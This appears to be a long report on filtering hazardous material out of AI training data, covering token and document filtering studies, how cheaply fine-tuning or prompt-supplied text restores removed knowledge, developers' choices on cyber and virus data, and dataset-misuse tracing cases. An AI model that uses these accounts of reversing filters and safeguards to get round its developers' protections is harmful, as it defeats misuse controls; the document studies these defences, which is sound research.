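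When an almost entirely harmless document contains a hazardous sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the hazardous sentence. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier to label each token separately. In one of their examples, an article about water-saving farming mentions food poisoning, and a token filter aimed at medicine removes a few words and leaves the rest.

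The researchers removed medical tokens in two ways. In the first, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them. Token filters did less harm to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to keep, than document filters that reduced medical ability by the same amount.

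They also trained models of different sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse on larger models. For each filtered model, they worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it at predicting medical text. With the blank marker, their largest model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in proteins.

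The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. In conversation they were often confidently wrong, and one answer classified bone cysts as bacteria. The models kept their general scientific knowledge, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

The trend with scale is encouraging for filtering, because a leading lab would have no use for a method that worked only on small models. But the 7,000-fold figure for computing reflects how well a model predicts medical text, not how much it could help someone planning harm. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from material it finds with a search tool. Their largest model was tiny compared with commercial chatbots.

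### Whether the knowledge stays out

Removing knowledge from a model is of limited use if someone can easily put it back. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and modify them, often by training them further (fine-tuning).

Fine-tuning easily removes most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps can consistently undo earlier methods. They compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to erode that protection, but it had no such effect on the filtered models, which had no suppressed knowledge of biology to recover.

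The researchers then trained the filtered models on the weapons-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. By this measure, filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the safeguards added later. O'Brien and colleagues do not present this as a high barrier, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand. They expected the main difficulty to be obtaining good data. Building the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000.

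Maiwald and colleagues report that the computing needed to recover their largest protein model's lost performance cost between $47 and $79. This excludes the work of finding and preparing data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. They also estimate that one of the training runs in O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost about $50. So filtering, though much harder to reverse than other safeguards, is still cheap to reverse for someone with the data and the skill.

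The advantage of filtering over erasing knowledge after pretraining varies by experiment. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much further training to recover the knowledge as a model whose developers had tried to erase it after pretraining. With token removal, the ratio was 13. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less further training relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. A leading lab therefore can't determine from any of these studies how much further training would undo filtering in a model hundreds of times larger.

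A newer method may make it harder to add back knowledge that was filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data but regularly interrupted the training with steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. To catch up, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text that the researchers wanted to keep, although this trade-off was better in larger models.

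Restricting the training data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, would be another way to make misuse harder. Their proposal depends on models not generalising far beyond their data, and Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that they don't. When they removed only some viral families from the data, a mid-sized model became worse mainly at those families, so it evidently could not work out the missing patterns from other viruses.

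Someone can also supply the missing text in the prompt without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the text, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

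At the time, the researchers thought this weakness mattered little because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. O'Brien has since changed his mind, writing in a series of online posts that he had reasoned too much from the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). He notes that he can program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a model that can read a hazardous paper and act on it helps even a person who could have read the paper alone. He now worries that the study, his best-known result, "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies will treat filtering as sufficient.

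The same weakness can be an advantage when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Vaccine researchers would regain most of the lost ability, while the public version would still lack the sensitive information.

### Lost science

The most common objection to filtering is that it removes useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively. Rathi and Radford's experiment is an extreme case, since their filter succeeded by making models useless for ordinary questions about health. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, note that limiting a model's abilities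 can also conflict with a developer's commercial aims.

The measured losses from filtering were small, and researchers can reduce them by replacing the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did in the final phase of training. But the tests mostly resemble school and university exams, and none of the four studies measured the loss of the specialised knowledge that a filter is most likely to remove. A virologist needs that knowledge, and may get little help from a model that can pass a biology exam.

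Giving different users different models would avoid part of the problem. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and train a second version on the removed material for trusted users. The developer could build the second version from the filtered model, which regains much of the missing ability early in the extra training. This protects the work of scientists the developer knows and approves, but does less for students or for researchers in countries where the developer can't check credentials.

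### Labelling errors

Filtering also depends on labels that are never fully accurate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, identifies labeling data well at scale as the critical challenge. To measure the effect of mistakes, Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removed far more text, but then the models got worse at everything else.

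Good labels may become harder to find as models improve. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to help with labelling.

As an alternative to filtering, *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes keeping the hazardous data but steering what the model learns from it into a designated part of its parameters, which the developer can then delete. The paper reports that earlier work on this approach still succeeded when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples, a level at which filtering fails. The method also yields two models from one training run, one with the hazardous knowledge and one without.

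Filtering might not be enough even with perfect labels. A commenter on O'Brien's posts objected that a model with a good grasp of general science could work out the dangerous parts for itself, and that only crippling its general reasoning would prevent this. The protein results are evidence against this objection for small, specialised models, but they are weak evidence about leading models, which know far more and reason through problems step by step. Filtering is likely to be most useful where the dangerous knowledge consists of detailed facts that reasoning alone can't supply, such as laboratory results.

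### Whether ignorance makes a model harder to control

Some researchers argue that a model must understand harm to avoid it, and there is evidence for this for offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that the effect of filtering depends on what is removed, because a model can pick up rudeness from almost any text but learns technical knowledge from a small number of documents and won't have it if those are left out.

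Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge of a subject makes a model harder to control. They taught their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model and declined medical questions about twice as often. The model trained with document filtering did badly and refused many harmless requests. Removing knowledge of a subject therefore doesn't have to make a model harder to control, but a crude filter can.

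### Censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, raise the political objection that techniques for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model can also keep out anything else a government or company dislikes. They cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from their training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords, including terms about subverting state power. This resembles the method in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which used a list of different terms. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has also built a set of approved texts for training.

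The effects can spread to models whose developers have no wish to censor. Ball and Hackemann point to studies in which Western models also limited their answers on political subjects when users wrote in simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese text available for training, which state censorship had already shaped.

Filtering data before pretraining is the hardest to abuse of the methods that Ball and Hackemann examine, because it requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. It also has the deepest effects, because users who get a refusal know that something is being withheld, but they get no sign of what is missing from a model trained without any text about an event.

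One reply is that censors don't need this research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban foreign models, as China has done. They also acknowledge that courts and constitutions limit such abuses in democracies. They don't want safety research to stop. They propose that developers open their methods and data at least to independent auditors, researchers build tests for suppressed information, and users have competing models to choose from.

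The objection is strongest against secret filtering. The same code can filter out weapons biology or political dissent, so outsiders can tell which only if they know what is removed. Fuller disclosure would therefore also make political filtering easier to detect.

### From test models to products

Filtering is now a practical option for developers. The experiments show that it can remove some hazardous knowledge, and that a simple version uses under 1% of the training budget and does little measurable harm to general abilities. A lab that doesn't filter can't easily argue that nobody knows how, but it can still argue that the scientific losses are too great, or that other safeguards work better for a model it keeps on its own servers.

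Anthropic's experiment shows that some of its staff took misuse seriously enough to train several models from scratch. Chen and colleagues give misuse as their reason and cite the company's safety policy. But none of these experiments is evidence that labs filter the data for the models they sell. The researchers built their models for study, and a company can run a successful experiment and then decide against using the method.

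Rathi and Radford write that most leading labs use basic data filtering for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account of it in what the developers had published. EleutherAI published its filtering code and both the filtered and unfiltered models, so that anyone could repeat the comparison between them.

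## Cases in which developers left data or tasks out of training

Some developers have disclosed what they left out of the training of models they released. In 2026, Anthropic avoided training several models on hacking tasks. Earlier, OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the training data for gpt-oss, its downloadable models, and the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, removed viruses from theirs. Any of these omissions could count as the strongest level of evidence, a decision that a developer changed because of concern about misuse.

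### Anthropic and hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to try new safeguards on weaker models first and began with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower its hacking ability while preserving its other skills. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, notes that Anthropic was advertising gains in software engineering at the same time.

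The word "experimented" leaves open whether the efforts worked. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. According to the system card for the next model, Opus 4.7 produced a working exploit in 1.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. The gap could be due to the experiment or to Mythos Preview being much stronger overall. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained in the usual way, as researchers did in the filtering experiments.

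In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. This appears under the heading of safety, just after the statement that Opus 5 does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities. Concern about misuse was therefore fairly clearly the reason, although Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

The policy concerns tasks, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic removed writing about hacking from the pretraining data. A model can be trained on thousands of security manuals without ever being trained on tasks that reward it for breaking into a system. It can also be trained on ordinary programming tasks, which teach much of what an attacker needs to know.

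Anthropic published the following results in the Opus 5 system card. It ran the tests with safeguards off, so they measure the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox | 22 | 131 | 221 |
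| Complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

On OSS-Fuzz, a model receives a fully patched program and a place to start testing it, but no hint about where a flaw might be. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, but built fewer than a third as many complete exploits. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, while attackers also need to exploit them. If avoiding cyber training had produced this profile, Anthropic would have given up much of the model's offensive value while keeping much of its defensive value.

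The gap looks smaller on the other tests. Opus 5 built three quarters as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and nearly 60% as many on Firefox. On both tests, Opus 5 also scored far above Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic had followed the same policy. The number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold in two months without any deliberate cyber training.

The UK AI Security Institute found even less difference when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks. Opus 5 completed an attack on a corporate network in eight of ten attempts, a result the institute considered comparable to Mythos 5's. On a harder network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model the institute had tested. The networks were small and nobody was actively defending them, so the results don't establish that Opus 5 could break into a well-run company. But they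 are evidence that a model can become a capable attacker without special training.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the institute's tests, and that the institute sees attack skills increasingly emerging from general gains in programming and autonomy. A lab that wants to sell a coding assistant can't easily avoid teaching its model the skills that hacking draws on, even if it declines to teach hacking itself.

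It is unclear how much the policy contributed to Opus 5's weakness at exploits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the gap with Mythos 5 to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Opus 5's results outside security support his view. It matched or beat Mythos 5 on many of those tests, so a general lack of ability does not fully explain why it lagged at exploits. But Opus 4.8 was also much better at getting partway to an exploit than at completing one, as one would expect if the last steps are the hardest.

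### What the policy cost Anthropic

The most obvious drawback is that Anthropic sold a model that was worse at some security work than it could have been. A model that writes good exploits would help with penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much business it gave up.

Anthropic probably gave up little by training Opus 5 less on cybersecurity. The model still led on several coding and office-work tests, and Anthropic kept a stronger model for security specialists. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had released one model in two forms the month before. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that sent cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards. Anthropic therefore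 left the cybersecurity ability in Fable 5 and tried to block its use, whereas it tried to develop less of that ability in Opus 5.

Anthropic combined the omission with filters on Opus 5 that block requests to write exploits. The filters also block requests to search compiled programs for flaws, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. All users can search source code for flaws, and Anthropic expected the filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Customers who found Fable 5's filters irritating would welcome fewer interventions, so the omission may also have had a commercial benefit.

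### Whether Opus 5.5 kept the policy

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic reports that it equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. This was a large jump from Opus 5, which Anthropic had found substantially worse than Mythos 5.1 on almost all such tests.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still avoided cyber training for Opus 5.5. In the paragraph on cyber tests in the Opus 5 system card's summary, Anthropic stated that it had not specifically trained the model for such tasks. The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. Either the policy had ended after only two models and less than four months, or it no longer kept the Opus line behind Anthropic's specialist model.

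For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on its filters to prevent misuse. It applied the same rules as on Opus 5 but temporarily set a wider margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model or its filters into allowing a forbidden request. With a wider margin, the filters wrongly flag more legitimate requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working to reduce these errors. The company was willing to annoy some legitimate customers to prevent misuse, but this small sacrifice concerned permitted uses, not training.

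Anthropic said that Sonnet 5, one of its cheaper models, was not optimised for cyber capabilities and that its skill in that area probably came from general ability. This is a weaker claim than saying the company avoided such training, since a developer may leave out a subject merely because it has other priorities. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next version was about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 5. Anthropic therefore gave it the kind of restrictions previously kept for its most capable models, and sent riskier requests to Sonnet 5.

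Anthropic's policy on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence than a general assurance about safety, because the company named a specific group of tasks, said it had deliberately left them out, and published results that outsiders could partly check with their own tests. But it has not published the original training plan or any record of the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped valuable tasks it had meant to use or made a policy of omitting tasks it had little need for. The policy is therefore weaker evidence than a documented change of plan would be.

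### Training models to help defenders

OpenAI did nearly the opposite with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Machine Herald (2026), citing The Decoder and CNBC, reports that OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.5 to be more permissive on security tasks and began offering it to a small group of vetted security teams on 7 May 2026. OpenAI had released the ordinary GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that model underwent targeted testing for advanced cyber and biology capabilities before release.

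A developer can train a model to refuse fewer requests without teaching it anything new about hacking. GPT-5.5 was already about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and the decision affected who could use that ability. Anthropic does something similar without training a separate model, by switching off some of Opus 5's filters for organisations it has checked.

The argument for giving vetted users a more permissive model is that defenders have to work quickly. A security team that has found a flaw may need a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, and a refusal leaves the team slower than an attacker who uses a less restricted model. The main argument against it is that the developer must rely on its vetting. A dishonest employee or a stolen password could let an attacker use the permissive model to write exploits, which would not be a risk if the developer had kept that ability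 out of the model.

Developers can also pay for training material that teaches skills other developers leave out. OpenAI lists material by hired professionals among its sources of training data for GPT-5.5. Material by virologists or penetration testers can make a model more useful to other specialists and, for the same reason, more useful for harm. Expert material is especially important because it may contain practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. A developer could carefully filter out hazardous web pages and then buy better instruction in the same subject, so a complete account of its data choices has to cover both what it removed and what it commissioned.

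A lab that trains on security tasks may still have considered misuse and concluded that defenders will gain more than attackers, or that it can keep attackers out. An outsider would need a review with a date on it to judge whether the lab reached that conclusion before training.

### The biology in gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight large language models since 2019. It filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model that ran on OpenAI's servers. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

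In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release. Filtering training data is one of the few precautions that still have some effect at that point.

It is hard to determine how much useful knowledge the filtering removed because OpenAI did not publish an unfiltered version of gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model scored close to o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test of conversations about health, so the filtering evidently left plenty of medical knowledge. That result is weak evidence about virology, where the loss would probably be greatest. OpenAI separately tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, but a test of the finished model cannot isolate the effect of the filtering.

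Halving a dataset is also a much milder step than removing it. If a hazardous fact appears in ten documents, a random half of the dataset will almost certainly include at least one of them. The model may learn the fact less well from fewer examples, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn technical knowledge from a few documents. Halving is more likely to weaken a model's general command of a subject than to remove any particular piece of knowledge.

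OpenAI's account is still more informative than the reference to "safety" in its summary for GPT-5.5, because it identifies the hazard, the stage of training and the origin of the filter. The reuse of the filter also implies that OpenAI had screened data for a product it sold, not only for models it gave away. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI had indeed listed CBRN information among the hazards it filtered out.

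Applying the filter to gpt-oss required little new work, because OpenAI had already built it and tried it on a commercial model. Cutting the biology datasets is better evidence of a sacrifice, because a developer normally wants more good scientific text. OpenAI has not published the share of documents that the filter removed, how many of them were harmless, or when it decided on the cuts. Its statement is detailed and the decision probably did change, but OpenAI has not released the records that would confirm this.

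### Viruses left out of biological models

Developers of biological models can exclude data by organism, because databases already label most sequences that way. This is more precise than using a classifier to identify web pages about dangerous viruses.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025, learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its training data contained about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which are useful in research and can treat bacterial infections.

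Evo 2's developers excluded some viral genomes from its training data to prevent misuse. They had a strong reason to worry about it, because they published the model, its code and its training data. Viral genomes are short, so the exclusion removed little data, but it left Evo 2 unable to do a job that many virologists would want from it. When the developers tested it on proteins from viruses that infect humans, its predictions of the effects of mutations were about as bad as chance. It remained useful for viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used Evo models to design some that worked in the laboratory.

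EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, made a similar choice in 2024 for ESM3-open, the open version of its ESM3 family of models, which work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. The company trained ESM3-open without viral sequences or sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed the model's ability to follow prompts that used keywords about viruses and toxins.

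ESM3-open was also the smallest model in the family, with 1.4 billion parameters. The largest had 98 billion, and customers could use it only through EvolutionaryScale's servers. The company therefore gave up less than if it had applied the exclusion to its best model. This arrangement is reasonable, since the company could monitor use on its servers but couldn't control a downloaded copy. It also makes it more credible that misuse was the reason for the exclusion, because concerns about quality or copyright would have applied to every model.

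Excluding data has not fully removed the ability, because outsiders can restore some of it by training an open model further on public viral data. This limits the protection these developers achieved, but it is not evidence that they failed to consider misuse.

Evo 2 is the clearest example of a changed decision of these cases. Its developers disclosed what they removed and why, had to decide before pretraining, and tested whether the removal had the intended effect. They also published the training data, so outsiders can check that the viruses are missing, whereas they have to take Anthropic's and OpenAI's word on the equivalent point.

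The comparison is a little unfair to the companies. Arc is a nonprofit with no general-purpose product to protect, and viral genomes are easier to identify than hazardous ideas in English text. A list of excluded viral families also reveals less than a list of excluded documents would.

### How common such precautions are

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are exceptions among biological AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguard. That figure would include tools with limits on access as well as those with data left out of training, so the share whose developers changed the training data is at most 3% and probably lower.

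The other 97% of developers weren't necessarily careless. Many biological tools do narrow jobs, such as predicting whether a protein will dissolve in water, and would be of little use to someone planning an attack, so their makers may have seen no need for a safeguard. A survey of this kind also depends on what developers write down, so it would miss a team that left out a dataset without saying so.

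RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, dealt with the first problem by concentrating on leading tools. In their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), they assessed 57 of them for how much they could contribute to misuse and how mature they were. They placed 13 in the group that most urgently needed attention, and eight of those were fully open.

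The survey of 375 tools measures how common precautions are, including among tools that may not need them. The index identifies where precautions matter most, and its results are more worrying because a harmless purpose can't explain why a developer released a high-risk tool without restriction. Neither count shows whether a developer weighed the risk and decided that open science was worth it or, like the researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, never thought about misuse.

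### Sorting biological data by risk

Each developer must currently decide for itself which viruses are too dangerous to include in training data. Arc removed all viruses that infect eukaryotes, while EvolutionaryScale also removed listed toxins. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a common standard of five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 for unrestricted data to 4 for the most dangerous. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels that laboratories use to match their precautions to the organisms they handle.

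The scheme sorts data by what a model could learn from it as well as by the organism it comes from. An exclusion based only on species would treat a virus's genome the same as a table linking thousands of mutations to measured changes in how well the virus infects cells. A model can learn much more from the table, because it shows which mutations matter.

The most important objection from researchers who favour open data is that scientists respond to outbreaks faster when everyone can see the data. Chinese and Australian scientists published the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days without waiting for a sample. A rule that delayed such a release by even a few weeks could lead to many deaths.

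Supporters can answer that most data would stay open and that an emergency could justify exceptions, but this is less convincing for data at the highest levels. The scheme would put some of its tightest controls on data about how viruses evade immunity. Such data could help someone design a more dangerous strain, but vaccine makers also use it to anticipate new variants.

Another objection concerns fairness. Well-funded universities can handle applications, security checks and secure computing facilities more easily than small laboratories. Scientists in poorer countries collect many of the samples that outbreak research depends on, but they could need a foreign institution's permission to use the results. Remote access to a secure facility would reduce the practical burden, but someone would still decide who qualifies.

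Critics can also point out that much of the data is already public. People have copied the main sequence databases many times, and a new rule cannot recall those copies, which limits what the scheme can achieve for familiar viruses. Restrictions would work better for unpublished experimental results, which is a reason to act before laboratories produce much larger datasets for training AI.

A common standard would also make developers' decisions easier to judge. With agreed levels, a developer could state, for example, that it had trained on nothing above level 2, without publishing its sources. An auditor could check this against the training data. A developer that used level 4 data would have to explain why.

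## Tracing studies: what became of data after it was collected

Once a dataset is in circulation, researchers can find out who used it and for what. This also helps them judge the people who collected it, because the collectors may have been able to foresee a use that turned up repeatedly.

### How researchers trace later uses

Tracing studies usually start with citations. People who publish a dataset normally describe it in a paper, and anyone who uses the data should cite that paper. Researchers gather the papers that cite it, read a sample, and record which used the data and which only mentioned it. They then repeat the search for derived datasets, which reuse the original material or add labels to it, and for models trained on the original data.

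| Record | What researchers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Who used the data in published work, and when | Use by companies, police forces or criminals who don't publish |
| Derived datasets and models | New tasks that people found for old data | Derivatives whose makers don't name the original |
| Patents that cite research | Commercial uses that inventors wanted to protect | Whether anyone built the invention |
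| Licences | What the collectors allowed, and whether later copies kept the terms | Whether users obeyed them |
| Websites' instructions to crawlers | Which site owners object to AI training | Whether developers complied |

Even published uses of datasets are hard to trace. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan could not identify the dataset in 42 of 446 citations and struggled with about 50 more. Some datasets had no name, and none of the 38 they checked had a permanent identifier like those journals give to papers.

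Tracing counts are therefore minimums. They also capture secondary use much better than misuse, because people who intend harm have good reason not to publish what they do.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Peng and colleagues studied three datasets of faces and people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, from 2007, contains news photographs for testing whether software can recognize when two pictures show the same person. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, held about 10 million images of supposed celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary citizens. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, held video of people on Duke University's campus for testing systems that follow a person from one camera to the next.

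The researchers sampled 946 of the papers that cited these datasets or their popular derivatives. One researcher then read each paper to determine what data it had used.

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC stayed in use after their creators took them down in April 2019. An outside investigation had raised concerns about how the creators collected the images and who was using the datasets, including companies tied to mass surveillance.

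| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Original dataset | No copy found | Available on two other sites |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 2 | 5 |
| Online repositories still offering trained models | None found | 20 |

The sample covered a fifth of the relevant papers, so the full totals for 2020 were probably about 365 and 270. Almost all the DukeMTMC uses came through derivatives, and 63 of the 73 came through one derivative, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person again.

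The creators had also failed to tell people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told journalists that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics guidelines, but this explanation did not appear in official channels. A student who downloaded a derivative in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

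People also used the images for tasks the collectors hadn't set. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical concerns. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone added face masks to the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild to help software recognise masked people. Critics saw this as a threat to people who cover their faces for privacy.

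The licences restrained people less than their wording suggests. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but 18 of 21 repositories offering models trained on it used licences that permit commercial use. DukeMTMC's licence also banned commercial use, but such a ban doesn't stop a government from using the data for surveillance.

Two of the three datasets were in the study because their creators had withdrawn them, so the results can't establish how often ordinary datasets cause problems. The results are good evidence that withdrawing a dataset works badly once the data has spread. A withdrawal after bad publicity shows that the creators changed their decision, but not that they considered misuse before release.

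### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

Citations between papers reveal little about what companies do with research, so Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined patents for *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025). They analysed more than 19,000 papers presented at a major computer-vision conference from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers, according to Nature Asia's press summary (2025).

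The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced by far the most. The technologies included tools for recognising faces, detecting people as they shop, and analysing homes, streets and offices. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

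The study is strong evidence of a connection between the research and surveillance, but weaker evidence of how much surveillance resulted. The conference grew greatly over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers doesn't imply a fivefold rise in the share that led to surveillance. Extracting data about humans is also a broad category, which includes detecting pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them. And a company may patent an invention that it never builds.

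Whether that surveillance counts as misuse depends on who is watching whom and under what law. A hospital that monitors patients for falls and a police force that tracks protesters might rely on the same paper, and both would be making secondary use of the research.

Kalluri and colleagues also noticed that papers often referred to people as "objects", which can obscure a method's potential for surveillance. This may be more habit than concealment, because "object detection" is the field's ordinary name for finding things in pictures. Either way, a paper that never mentions surveillance is poor evidence that its authors hadn't thought of it, since by the 2010s they could have looked up two decades of patents.

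### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Some of the material in LAION-5B was illegal to possess, whereas the controversy over the face datasets concerned how the collectors had obtained the images and what people did with them. LAION, a nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. As Gizmodo explains, LAION-5B is a list of links to images on the web, with a description of each. LAION did not store the pictures, but a developer who followed the links would download them.

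In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset for child sexual abuse material. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had become suspicious after seeing keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that finds pictures similar to ones already on file. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that he found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because matching against known images can miss new ones.

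Ordinary quality checks would almost certainly have missed these images. The dataset had more than five billion entries, so a random sample of one million would have contained, on average, fewer than one suspected instance. LAION needed a tool designed specifically to detect such material.

The discovery also bears on misuse of the finished models. The Stanford researchers and the child safety group Thorn had already found that people could use open image generators to make realistic abuse imagery. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that developers had trained such models directly on real abuse images. It doesn't establish how much those images contributed to what the models could produce.

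LAION took down LAION-5B and an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, in December 2023, saying it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2024) reports that LAION put a cleaned LAION-5B back online the following year with thousands of links removed. The new version protects developers who start from it, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old one, and LAION cannot recall copies of those models or of the old dataset.

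Since then, large developers have begun to say in the summaries that EU law requires that they filter out illegal material, but the summaries contain no results that would let outsiders judge how well the filtering works.

The dataset's builders struck Thiel as AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. That would make LAION's failure similar to the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where nobody had thought to ask about misuse. The companies that trained on LAION-5B could also have searched it, but when one organisation collects data and another trains on it, each can assume that the other has checked.

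### Web pages

Most training text was written for human readers. Website owners can object to other uses in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues) traced these objections on 14,000 web domains that had supplied three widely used training datasets. It used archived copies of the sites from 2016 to April 2024 to date changes in the owners' rules.

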